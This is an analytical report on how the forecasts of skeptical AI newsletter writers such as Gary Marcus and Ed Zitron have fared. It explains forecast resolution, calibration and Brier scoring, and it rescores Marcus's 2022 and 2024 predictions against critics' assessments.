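# How the predictions of skeptical AI newsletters have turned out

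## The writers, their forecasts and how a forecast is scored

Skeptical AI newsletters are email and web publications whose writers argue that technology companies and much of the press oversell artificial intelligence. Most of their arguments concern generative AI, which produces text, images or video, and especially large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released the best-known product of this kind, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022. Company heads soon made big promises about the technology, and the newsletters found an audience among people who doubted those promises.

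Some of these writers also publish forecasts, which are statements about the future that later evidence could show to be right or wrong. A few have now made enough of them to have a track record.

### The writers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, started the newsletter *Marcus on AI* in May 2022. It had 50,000 subscribers by January 2025 and has since listed more than 123,000. In one of his first posts, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus criticized scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power and data. He granted that scaling had produced impressive systems. But the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut on a horse and still fail when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one, and he took such errors as a sign that the field should go back to studying how people reason and learn.

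Marcus expects AI to succeed. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton associated him with the view that superintelligence might never come. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as resourceful and wide-ranging as a person) will arrive, but not soon, and that it will require hybrid systems in which language models are one tool among many. He added that language models are overrated and already dangerous, and that the two claims are compatible.

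Ed Zitron's case against AI is mainly that the business is unsound, though he also thinks little of the technology. According to *About Where's Your Ed At*, he runs a public relations firm, hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, once wrote about video games for a living, and has a newsletter circulation of 105,000. By his own count in *2025 a retrospective*, circulation grew from about 47,000 to 88,500 during 2025. His concern began with OpenAI's finances. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, he recalls reading in June 2024 that the company could lose $5 billion that year. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, published in July 2025, he compared more than $560 billion of capital spending by five large companies over two years with about $35 billion of AI revenue, and concluded that the whole boom was unstable.

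Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, write a newsletter that they say has over 60,000 readers. It was originally called *AI Snake Oil*, a project they describe in *at a glance* as calling out dubious and harmful AI applications already in use. In September 2025 they renamed it after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the essay's thesis that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that because deployment is slow, its effects on society will be gradual even if the models improve quickly. They compare AI to electricity and tell readers not to take them for AI skeptics, and the label does fit them less well than it fits the other writers in this report.

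Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and work, joined the debate in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. He argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the leaps up to GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. When bigger pretraining runs yielded smaller improvements than before, he wrote, companies turned to refining finished models for particular tasks. He compared this to souping up a car after the factory has stopped making faster ones. He expected this refinement to lead to better products but no further large leaps.

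Different evidence would count against each position. A sudden jump in what models can do would count against Newport, and against Marcus if scaling alone produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns how fast people and institutions adapt. Such a thesis is also hard to score. Healthy profits at OpenAI would count most against Zitron, though Marcus also doubts the business because he thinks no company has a technical moat, meaning a lead in the technology that competitors cannot soon copy.

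### Forecasts, criticisms and warnings

Most of what these newsletters publish is criticism of the present, which has to be separated from forecasts before scoring. Zitron wrote in July 2025 that nobody except the chipmaker Nvidia was making a profit on generative AI. That claim was already true or false when he wrote it, so even if true, it is not evidence of foresight. Marcus wrote in January 2025 that profits from AI models would stay modest or nonexistent through the year. His claim is about nearly the same subject, but it is a forecast because the outcome was not yet known.

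Someone who warns that a thing could happen has not predicted that it will, and should get neither credit nor blame for the outcome. In his review of his own record, Marcus included a 2023 "prediction" that OpenAI might someday look like the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. He reported that events had not confirmed it, but because he wrote "might" and "someday", they could not have refuted it either. Warnings can still be very valuable. Marcus himself argues that if there is even a 5% chance he is wrong about diminishing returns from language models, governments should start preparing now.

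Writers often describe the present and forecast the future in the same sentence. In his July 2025 essay, Zitron complains of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that do not work and never will. Only the claim that they never will work is a forecast, and it is a very bold one. An auditor has to split such sentences and score only the part about the future.

### Resolution and the four verdicts

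Resolution is the decision, by a stated rule and date, on whether a forecast came true. The rule should define success and name the source to check, and an auditor should settle it before looking at the outcome, because someone who knows the answer can easily find a generous or harsh reading. One of Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 nearly meets this standard. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage by the end of that year. The prediction has a fixed list of tasks, a number and a deadline, but it leaves open who judges whether a system has solved a task.

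Other forecasts are hard to score this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact, because the concept is too imprecise. A few of their forecasts are easier to check. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, although people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" outperforming them.

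Each forecast gets one of four verdicts. It is *right* if the outcome matches its ordinary meaning by the deadline, and *wrong* if the outcome does not. It is *partly right* if only some of its claims hold, or if it correctly predicts the direction of a change but is far off on the size. Marcus asked for partial credit for his forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, which he conceded was overstated because many people were still enthusiastic.

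*Cannot be scored* covers statements that are too vague for any fair rule and statements that had almost no way to fail. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 audit by the programmer Dan Luu, gives an example of the second kind. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Critics wrongly counted this as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu did not score it because OpenAI already expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position must find money or close.

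A verdict is based only on a forecast's outcome. Luu points out that someone could be right every time for bad reasons, or reason well and be unlucky. The quality of an argument therefore has to be judged separately.

### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

The four verdicts don't distinguish a hesitant guess from a flat assertion. Forecasts with stated probabilities can also be scored for calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of forecasts that come true. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely, about nine in ten happen. Checking this takes a fair number of forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% gets all ten right only about 35% of the time, and seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so one miss in ten is very weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

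Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who answers 50% to every question, on a set of questions where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes account of both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

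Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Take three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company will release a model by June | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A lawsuit will still be open in December | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A startup will go bankrupt this year | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

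The squared gaps add up to 0.94, and dividing by three gives about 0.31. This forecaster was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions but still scored worse than someone who said 50% every time. The failed 90% forecast contributed 0.81 of the 0.94. If the model had come out by June, that forecast would have added only 0.01, and the average would have been about 0.05.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. Someone who thinks 70% and says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

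Luu points out that in a long list, safe forecasts can hide a bad one. If the forecaster above had made only the failed 90% forecast, the score would be 0.81. With nine more forecasts at 99.9%, all correct, the average would fall to about 0.08, though we would know no more about the forecaster's judgment on hard questions. Because easy forecasts can improve a score this way, a forecaster should beat the status-quo forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are.

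The larger obstacle is that the skeptics rarely give probabilities. Marcus sorted his 2025 list into high, medium and low confidence, with no percentages. That allows a rough check of calibration (the high-confidence items should come true more often than the medium ones), but someone else would have to supply probabilities to calculate a Brier score. Zitron conveys confidence through strong language. He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the chief executive should have lost his job over it, and Gemini then passed the target. Luu would put several of Zitron's statements at 99.9999% or higher based on their wording, which is one reader's interpretation and probably too literal. The exact figure hardly affects the Brier score, though, because a miss at 99% already scores 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1.

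### Which date counts

Each forecast is judged as of its deadline, or as of the end of 2025 if it has none. Evidence from 2026 appears separately and does not change the verdict on any forecast that had already come due.

Without a cutoff, an undated forecast can stay open indefinitely. Luu observes that someone who keeps predicting the end of progress can respond to each failure by repeating the prediction with a later date. He also found that Zitron wrote at one point that dating predictions was not very useful, and made fewer dated ones afterwards. The cutoff is arbitrary, and it favors claims that something will never happen, because they are judged only on whether it happened by the end of 2025, which is a much easier test to pass. It also penalizes forecasts that come true after that date.

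A forecast about 2025 is scored on what happened in 2025, so the events of late 2026 cannot settle it. On 16 November 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the AI bubble seemed finally to have popped, and put Oracle's shares about 61% below their level when he had declared "peak bubble" in September 2025. A week later, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* that many of the major AI-related companies were hugely down for the year. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, connected the trouble to warnings he had been giving since August 2023. These events bear on whether he understood the industry's finances, but not on his suggestion that 2025 could be the year valuations began to fall. Likewise, a model that does something remarkable in 2026 does not refute a forecast about what models would do in 2025. The five new predictions published in *Marcus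 on AI* on 6 November 2026 are too recent to score.

### The model releases

Many of the forecasts depend on what OpenAI released and when, and the names of the releases are easy to confuse. Luu corrected his audit after someone pointed out that a Zitron prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. The list is in order of announcement.

- GPT-4, released 14 March 2023. The skeptics measure most later models against it.
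- o1, released as a preview on 12 September 2024 and in full on 5 December 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers.
- o3, announced 20 December 2024 and released 16 April 2025. Marcus published his 2025 list between the two dates.
- GPT-4.5, released 27 February 2025. A larger model in the line of GPT-4, without the reasoning training of o1 and o3.
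- GPT-5, released 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT it switches automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning.

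## Gathering the forecasts and deciding which can be scored

Suppose a newsletter writer has made 100 forecasts and half of them came true. A critic could make the record look hopeless by quoting ten of the misses, and the writer could make it look excellent with ten of the hits. Both would be quoting accurately, but their scores would be worthless because each chose the forecasts after seeing the results. This is selection bias, and it can easily matter more than any dispute over whether a particular forecast came true.

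Critics mostly collect failed predictions. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the commenter simianwords compiled a list of Zitron's failures, which by design leaves out anything he got right. It includes his 2024 remark that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video, and two old videos with titles saying that the bubble is bursting. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, treats Marcus in a similar way. Marcus had once listed 15 problems that the language model GPT-3 could not solve. The post tested o1 on some of Marcus's questions, beginning with a table of every US state, and o1 made none of the mistakes that Marcus had found. But a correct table of states doesn't settle whether Marcus was right to conclude from his list that more data makes a model more fluent without making it trustworthy.

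Sympathetic graders can bias how predictions are interpreted as well as which ones are included. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked the same predictions and rated 7% of them accurate.

An auditor can avoid the selection problem by taking every forecast from a fixed body of writing, or by sampling under a rule chosen in advance. This is easy with Marcus's yearly lists, which he published before the events. Most other forecasts are scattered through hundreds of long posts, so the auditor has to search for them.

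### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

David Goldblatt tried to collect every claim in the 474 posts that Gary Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022, and in March 2026 he published a dataset of 2,218 claims. He used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to extract and judge the claims in separate pipelines, then reconciled the results. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, which Goldblatt wrote as davegoldblatt, concludes that Marcus is right more often than wrong on claims that anyone can check, and that his best work is specific and technical.

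In the main pipeline, Claude gave each of the 2,218 claims a verdict from its own judgment of the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and kept no record of sources. In the second, a conservative cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the material into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by the AI companies. Goldblatt described these methods on Hacker News, in a discussion that the site frontpage has copied. He said that the pipelines agreed on high-confidence clusters, including security vulnerabilities and predictions of a bubble, and disagreed on borderline cases. Because one pipeline scored claims and the other themes, their disagreement can't be expressed as a simple error rate.

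The results varied a lot by subject. Claude marked about 68 of 120 claims about hallucination (57%) as supported, and about 26 of 63 claims about a bubble (41%) as contradicted. Goldblatt called Marcus's specific technical judgments sharp. He thought the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is hitting a wall. By his account, Marcus made these claims more and more often as the contradictions accumulated.

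Such repetition makes forecasts hard to count. A wrong forecast made 30 times counts as 30 errors in a tally by claim but one in a tally by theme. Repeating a safe, correct forecast likewise inflates a writer's score in a tally by claim. It seems fairer to count each distinct forecast once and note how often and how late the writer repeated it.

The bubble figure also depends heavily on when Claude judged the claims. An undated prediction of a crash looks contradicted until the crash happens. One commenter replied "yet" to Goldblatt's statement that the crash hadn't come.

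### What the critics said, and Goldblatt's answers

No human had checked the verdicts, as Goldblatt stated in the project's description. A commenter, latexr, wrote that the results might therefore be good, bad or mixed, and nobody could know which. Goldblatt accepted the criticism, pointed to the agreement between the pipelines, and invited readers to spot-check the public data. Latexr replied that Goldblatt was asking strangers to do work he should have done himself, which seems right. Checking a small random sample would have been enough to estimate the error rate. If people had checked 100 verdicts and found ten wrong, readers would have known that the overall rate was probably between 5% and 18%.

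Another commenter, dvt, opened the data and asked why Claude had marked particular claims as supported. One such claim was that Tesla's product names mislead customers about what the cars can do, which could cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that evidence for this exists, including federal safety investigations, but conceded that the dataset contains none of it. "Right now it's just 'Claude said so,'" he said. He described the project as closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict, but still useful for seeing how Marcus's claims cluster and change over time.

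Dvt also doubted the ChatGPT pipeline, because a company's own documents will rarely confirm that the company is doing badly. Goldblatt replied that the published figures came from the Claude pipeline, which did not use that method. He granted that using a language model to judge claims about language models was a deeper problem, and he had no good answer to it.

The company Lenz had five leading models judge 1,000 claims on a four-step scale from true to false, and all five gave the same verdict on only 328. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.639, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So using a different model as the judge would change many verdicts. When Claude and ChatGPT agree, that is some evidence that the verdict is right, but two models that learned from much the same text can also make the same mistake.

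Many of the claims are not forecasts, which is the most damaging objection for anyone interested in foresight. A commenter called cortesi picked out several that were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Another entry, about the limits of driver-assistance systems in 2023, is labeled "descriptive" and has no time horizon. Someone could use these labels to pull out the forecasts and score them separately. Without that step, "more right than wrong" mainly shows that Marcus describes AI's faults fairly accurately.

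Some commenters went further and said that Marcus only states what everyone already accepts. The 57% figure is hard to reconcile with that, since a list of truisms about hallucination should score higher. The totals are consistent with both of the explanations that readers offered. One reader thought Marcus was becoming more accurate every year. Another replied that he had merely learned to limit his specific criticisms to points of consensus and to keep his sweeping ones unfalsifiable.

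A writer can be right that models invent facts and that a company's accounts look bad, but wrong that the industry is about to collapse. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* uses Amazon to make this point against Zitron. An article full of Amazon's missteps and product recalls would not show that Amazon is a bubble, because the company makes a lot of money. A reader on Hacker News suggested scoring chains of claims, so that a true claim loses value when the writer uses it to support a false one. Goldblatt's dataset scores each claim on its own, though he agreed with the general complaint and called Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction". Scoring chains would be difficult, because the auditor would have to decide which claims support which conclusions. It is simpler to score the large claim separately and never average it with the small ones.

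### Forecasts that cannot fail

Once the statements about the present are gone, some of what is left still can't be scored, or can be scored only after repair.

The most common defect in these forecasts is a missing date. Zitron once predicted that a company would have to add subscriptions and implied that it would happen soon, but Luu left the prediction out of his audit because it had no deadline. The cutoff at the end of 2025 makes such forecasts scoreable, but a date from the forecaster is better. Tangermann reports in *Financial Expert Says OpenAI Is on the Verge of Running Out of Money* that the financial writer Sebastian Mallaby expected OpenAI to go bust within 18 months of January 2026, a forecast that comes due around July 2027.

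In the same article, Mallaby expects OpenAI to go bust in one place and predicts in another that it "could run out of money". The second forecast cannot turn out wrong. The same is true of Marcus's "might" about OpenAI and WeWork, and of his statement on 5 November 2026, under a headline about mayhem in the market, that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped".

Other forecasts lack a threshold. Zitron, in *AI Bubble 2027*, predicts that one of the major AI companies will collapse. A bankruptcy at OpenAI would plainly count, but it is much less clear whether a forced sale would, or a new funding round at a third of the old valuation, or the failure of a company that only some people call major. Zitron's remark in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" has the same weakness. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, but as Luu notes, someone could still insist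 that Meta is dying and hasn't died yet. A prediction that Meta's revenue would fall in 2025 could have been scored as wrong.

Forecasts of near certainties often have dates and thresholds, but they carry almost no information. Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus offered to bet Scott Alexander that it would still make many errors of reasoning. Alexander had argued that bigger models would fix most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, but Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* records that he declined the bet because he also expected those errors. Almost any outcome looks obvious afterwards, so an auditor who relies on memory to exclude "easy" forecasts may exclude good ones. It is safer to check what informed opponents said at the time. If they expected the same result, the forecast earns no credit for foresight.

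### Collapse or raise

An either-or forecast can sound bold while covering every likely outcome. Zitron, for example, said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Someone who posted a list of his failed predictions in a Reddit forum for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress left out the fundraising alternative and presented the statement as a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu could not tell whether that person was biased or had made an honest mistake.

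Zitron set out the thinking behind it in July 2024. Zitron, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, wrote that to last longer than two years the company would have to do five things:

- manage its difficult relationship with Microsoft, which was both its lifeline and a competitor
- raise more money than any startup in history, and keep doing so
- find a breakthrough that cut the cost of its models "by a factor of thousands of percent"
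- find another that gave the models entirely new uses
- make those uses valuable enough, through new and automated jobs, to justify the spending

He added that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse".

Read strictly, this forecast is bolder than collapse-or-raise, because Zitron required all five conditions. He was wrong if OpenAI lasted past July 2026 without meeting every one. OpenAI did last, but the forecast *cannot be scored*. The third condition has no literal meaning, because no cost can fall by more than 100%, and people could argue for years about whether a use is "entirely new".

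Later in 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, Zitron called it the largest venture round ever and said he had predicted it in late July. In July he had written that OpenAI needed record fundraising to survive, but he had not predicted that investors would provide it. If they had refused and the company had closed, he could have cited the same essay as a prediction of that. His critics quoted only the part about collapse and scored the essay as a miss, while Zitron counted it as a hit because of the part about fundraising. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by reading the original post.

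### A checklist for admitting a forecast

A forecast belongs in an audit if it passes these tests, which the auditor should apply before looking up what happened.

1. The auditor has found it in the writer's own words and read the sentences around it.
2. It came from a complete list or a sample drawn by a fixed rule, and it is not a repeat of one already admitted.
3. It concerns something still unknown when the writer published it.
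4. The writer says that the thing will or will not happen, or gives a probability.
5. It has a deadline, or a general cutoff can fairly supply one.
6. The auditor can describe an outcome that would make it wrong, clearly enough for a stranger to recognize.
7. Some informed person at the time expected, or could reasonably have expected, that outcome.

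## Scoring loosely worded forecasts from 2022 to 2024

On 10 March 2024, Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. Each is only a few words long, with no definitions and no named source to check it against. In his January 2025 review, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7. lhl, a pseudonymous writer on the social network Nostr, had scored the first four.

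| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | lhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat for anyone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | – |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 | – |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 1 | 0.1 | – |
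| Total | 7 of 7 | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

Habryka and lhl gave the same score to only one of the first four predictions, although their totals for the four were close, at 2.15 and 2 respectively. Readers can learn little from such totals without checking the individual scores.

### Habryka's inversion method

Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked more correct in hindsight. The opposite of "price wars", for example, was that AI companies would not have to keep cutting prices to stay competitive. He thought the original prediction fit 2024 better and gave it a full point.

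This is a good first step in scoring a vague forecast because it makes the scorer describe what would have made it wrong. It also shows which forecasts were too easy because no informed person would have believed the opposite.

But the score depends heavily on how the scorer words the opposite, and Habryka worded his after the year was over. His opposite of modest corporate adoption was that companies would either adopt almost no AI or adopt it about as fast as Americans had ever taken up a new technology. Substantial but not historic adoption would fit neither the forecast nor its opposite. Judging which description is closer also differs slightly from judging whether the forecast came true, which may be why Habryka ended up with scores like 0.35.

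### The less disputed items

The prediction about hallucinations was *right*, and nobody disputes it. The outcome was not obvious in advance. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the startup Inflection AI, forecast that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Marcus offered to bet him $25,000 and had received no reply when Nieman Lab reported on the offer.

The forecast of "price wars" is also *right*. Prices for models of GPT-4's quality fell steeply, though lhl took off half a point because the best models stayed expensive.

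The verdict on "very little moat" depends on the kind of moat. Habryka noted that the leading companies had all kept their places, and lhl noted that money, distribution and computing power still protected them. But Marcus seems to have meant a technological moat. That same month, he wrote in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* that OpenAI had no huge moat because many others were catching up. They did catch up, so this forecast is also *right*.

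The number of models is hard to score because nobody specified how to count them. Habryka used training compute, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI, and found more than 20 models at GPT-4's level from over ten companies. lhl named models from nine companies besides OpenAI, for a total of ten, which is just within the predicted range. Willison, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, used a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. By the end of the year, the original GPT-4 had dropped to around 70th place, and 18 organizations had models ranked above it.

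Marcus protested that only about two GPT-4-level models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised to hear there would be more. Others replied that forecasters who followed chip production had expected dozens since mid-2023. Marcus was right that these models would become common, and "seven or more" would have been correct, but the real number exceeded his upper limit, so the prediction is *partly right*.

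### Whether 2024 brought a massive advance

Habryka gave this prediction a zero. He considered reasoning models the biggest advance since the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also pointed out that OpenAI had announced o3's test results before the year ended.

This score annoyed Marcus the most. He said that almost everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by saying it was not, and that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

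The record supports Marcus on how bold this prediction was. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before January 2025 at 76%. By May the median estimate of its release date had slipped to December 2024, which still meant roughly even odds of a release that year. A forecast of 76% had a squared error of 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Marcus went against the crowd in predicting that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024, and he was right, although his words "or disappointing GPT-5" would also have covered a weak release.

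Still, the prediction begins with "no massive advance", and GPT-5 appears only in the parenthesis. If the parenthesis defines a massive advance, Marcus was right. If GPT-5 is only an example, a breakthrough under any other name would make him wrong. The first reading is odd because OpenAI could have refuted him just by calling o1 "GPT-5".

His essay from the same month suggests that he cared about more than the name. He wrote there that AI might be reaching a plateau "in terms of sheer capability". On that reading, o3 hardly matters, because OpenAI had released o1 in full by 5 December. (The o3 that it released the following April was reportedly a different model from the one it had tested in December anyway.)

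Some of the coding results collected by lhl make it difficult to say that progress had plateaued in 2024. On the Aider leaderboard, which tests how well models edit code, GPT-3.5 scored 57.9%, the original GPT-4 scored 66.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2% in 2024. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than twice the previous big jump, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the small reasoning model o1-mini scored 67.2%, compared with 32.5% for GPT-4.

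However, these are all coding tests, and reasoning models improved most in coding, mathematics and science. In his list for 2025, Marcus defined a "GPT-5 level" model as one that the community judged to be a huge leap "across the board". Probably no model from 2024 met that definition, but he wrote it nine months after the original prediction, when o1 was already out.

The fairest verdict is *partly right*. GPT-5 did not come, against the odds, and a large advance in capability did.

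One reader suggested that Marcus could have avoided the argument by predicting that no company would release a model in 2024 whose larger pretraining run made it as big an improvement on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. That prediction would have been clearly correct, but the reader added that few people he knew would have disagreed with it.

### Modest lasting corporate adoption

Habryka called this prediction extremely false and wrote that every corporation, even in slow-moving industries, was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus answered that many had tried, but that proofs of concept are not adoption, and that many articles and surveys described companies failing to get the returns they expected. Marcus's own review cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about early customers of Microsoft's assistant who wondered whether it was worth the money.

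The evidence Habryka gave is mostly about attempts. Others in the discussion cited surveys that support his side better. AI use was growing at an annual rate of 78% among businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey, 73% among businesses in the Chamber of Commerce's, and 38% among lawyers in the American Bar Association's. The consulting firm Bain found that the average number of AI uses in production at the companies it surveyed doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. Bain's figure is the hardest for Marcus to dismiss because it counts uses in production rather than pilots.

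However, none of these figures measures the level of adoption, which "modest" seems to describe. A share that rises from 4% of firms to 7% has grown by 75% but is still small. Disappointing returns don't show that Marcus was right either, since a company can adopt a tool widely and still be disappointed with it.

The three adjectives in "modest lasting corporate adoption" also make the forecast ambiguous. It could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, which is how Habryka read it. It could also mean that companies would try a lot of AI and keep only a modest amount. The second reading fits better with Marcus's March essay, which called most corporate work so far "preliminary". Habryka conceded that his case was weaker under that reading, and that nobody could yet know how much of the adoption would last.

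This forecast cannot be scored because it sets no threshold for "modest" and because no one could tell by the end of the year whether something was "lasting." A usable version would have named a survey and a number, such as the share of firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI.

### Whether Nvidia's earnings are AI profits

Habryka gave the profits prediction 0.1, mainly because of Nvidia. He wrote that Nvidia was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on operations, and that the AI boom was clearly the reason. Marcus said that Habryka was inventing his own definition. Marcus had excluded hardware companies from his review on the grounds that they profit from chips and not from models.

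Marcus's original wording supports this exclusion, though any exclusion that a forecaster announces after the event deserves suspicion. He predicted 7–10 models at GPT-4's level and profits "split 7–10 ways", so he evidently meant the companies that make the models. His March essay also linked profitability to the high cost of big models. Even a commenter who rejected most of Marcus's other complaints agreed with him on this point. The forecast was not about the whole industry, and as Habryka says, anyone who invested as if it were would have done badly.

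Even leaving out Nvidia, the prediction of modest profits split 7–10 ways was not right, because by Marcus's own account most of the companies involved had lost money. He was correct that building models would not be lucrative in 2024 and, if anything, too optimistic, so *partly right* seems fair. For 2025, he predicted "modest or nonexistent" profits, which covers losses.

### The range of defensible scores

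The table below scores the seven items, counting *partly right* as half a point. The last two columns show how much the score can vary under reasonable readings of the wording.

| Prediction | Verdict | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | partly right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No massive advance | partly right | 0 | 1 |
| Price wars | right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Little moat | right | 0.5 | 1 |
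| Hallucinations | right | 1 | 1 |
| Corporate adoption | cannot be scored | 0 | 1 |
| Profits | partly right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 of 6 scored | 3 | 6.5 |

A score anywhere from 3 to 6.5 out of 7 is defensible. Habryka's 3.25 is near the bottom of that range, though he said that 4 or even 5 would not be completely crazy. Marcus's 7 is just above the top, because any fair count of the models exceeds ten once Willison's leaderboard is included. More than half of the spread depends on whether "GPT-5" defines a massive advance or only illustrates one, and whether "modest" describes the amount of AI that companies adopted or the amount they would keep.

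### The December 2022 predictions about GPT-4

Marcus's earlier forecasts are longer, and most of them are easier to understand. On Christmas Day 2022, when ChatGPT was less than a month old, Marcus published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, with seven "dark predictions" about a model that OpenAI had not yet released. In short:

1. GPT-4 would still make many stupid errors, and people would find them hard to anticipate. *Right.*
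2. It would solve many of the questions in older tests, but its reasoning would remain unreliable, especially in long and complex situations, and nobody could trust it for medical advice. *Right.* GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of the LiveCodeBench problems.
3. Hallucinations would still be common, guardrails would be either too weak or too strong, and bad actors would eventually be able to replicate much of the model. *Right.* By the end of 2024, Meta and several other companies were giving away models of similar quality.
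4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to databases, virtual assistants and other programs. *Partly right.*
5. It would not be AGI. Without outside help it could not beat Meta's program Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile household robot. *Right.*
6. Alignment, meaning getting AI to do what people want and value, would remain unsolved, and users would discover hidden biases within days or months. *Right.*
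7. Scaling would help only up to a point, and within a decade the field would shift toward combining language models with many other techniques. This one is not due until the end of 2032.

The fourth prediction has turned out to be the least accurate. In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers a way to have GPT-4 return data in a format that other programs could read, and many products came to depend on it. By March 2024 Marcus himself saw "lots of progress" in putting GPT-4-class models into practice. But the connection between the models and other programs was still too unreliable to call him plainly wrong, since his standard was "predictable results".

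Five of the six predictions that have come due were right. That is a better record than the March 2024 list's, but these predictions were also safer. Scott Alexander refused to bet against Marcus about GPT-4's errors because he expected them too. Habryka's method also suggests that the predictions were safe. The opposite of the fifth prediction is that GPT-4 would be able to take on arbitrary tasks on its own. Although Marcus described tremendous optimism in the field, it is hard to find informed people who expected that much.

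The list also lacks thresholds. A model that gets one question in three wrong and a model that gets one in fifty wrong are both "unreliable", though they have very different uses. In 2025 Marcus republished nearly the whole essay after replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout. *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* presented this as a test of how much had changed since he was "right on the money". If the same sentences fit two models more than two years apart, the weaknesses may have persisted, or the sentences may be loose enough to fit almost anything. A reader made the second point by substituting an imaginary human expert called Alex and showing that the list described Alex fairly well, since surgeons and economists also make baffling mistakes. Another reader answered that people hold surgeons responsible for their mistakes, and that one surgeon's mistakes do not reach millions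 of people at once.

The essay also contains a forecast that departed from Marcus's usual skepticism. He guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow people's minds and expected it to eclipse ChatGPT. He was right, though he knew several people who had already tried GPT-4.

### The first death linked to a chatbot

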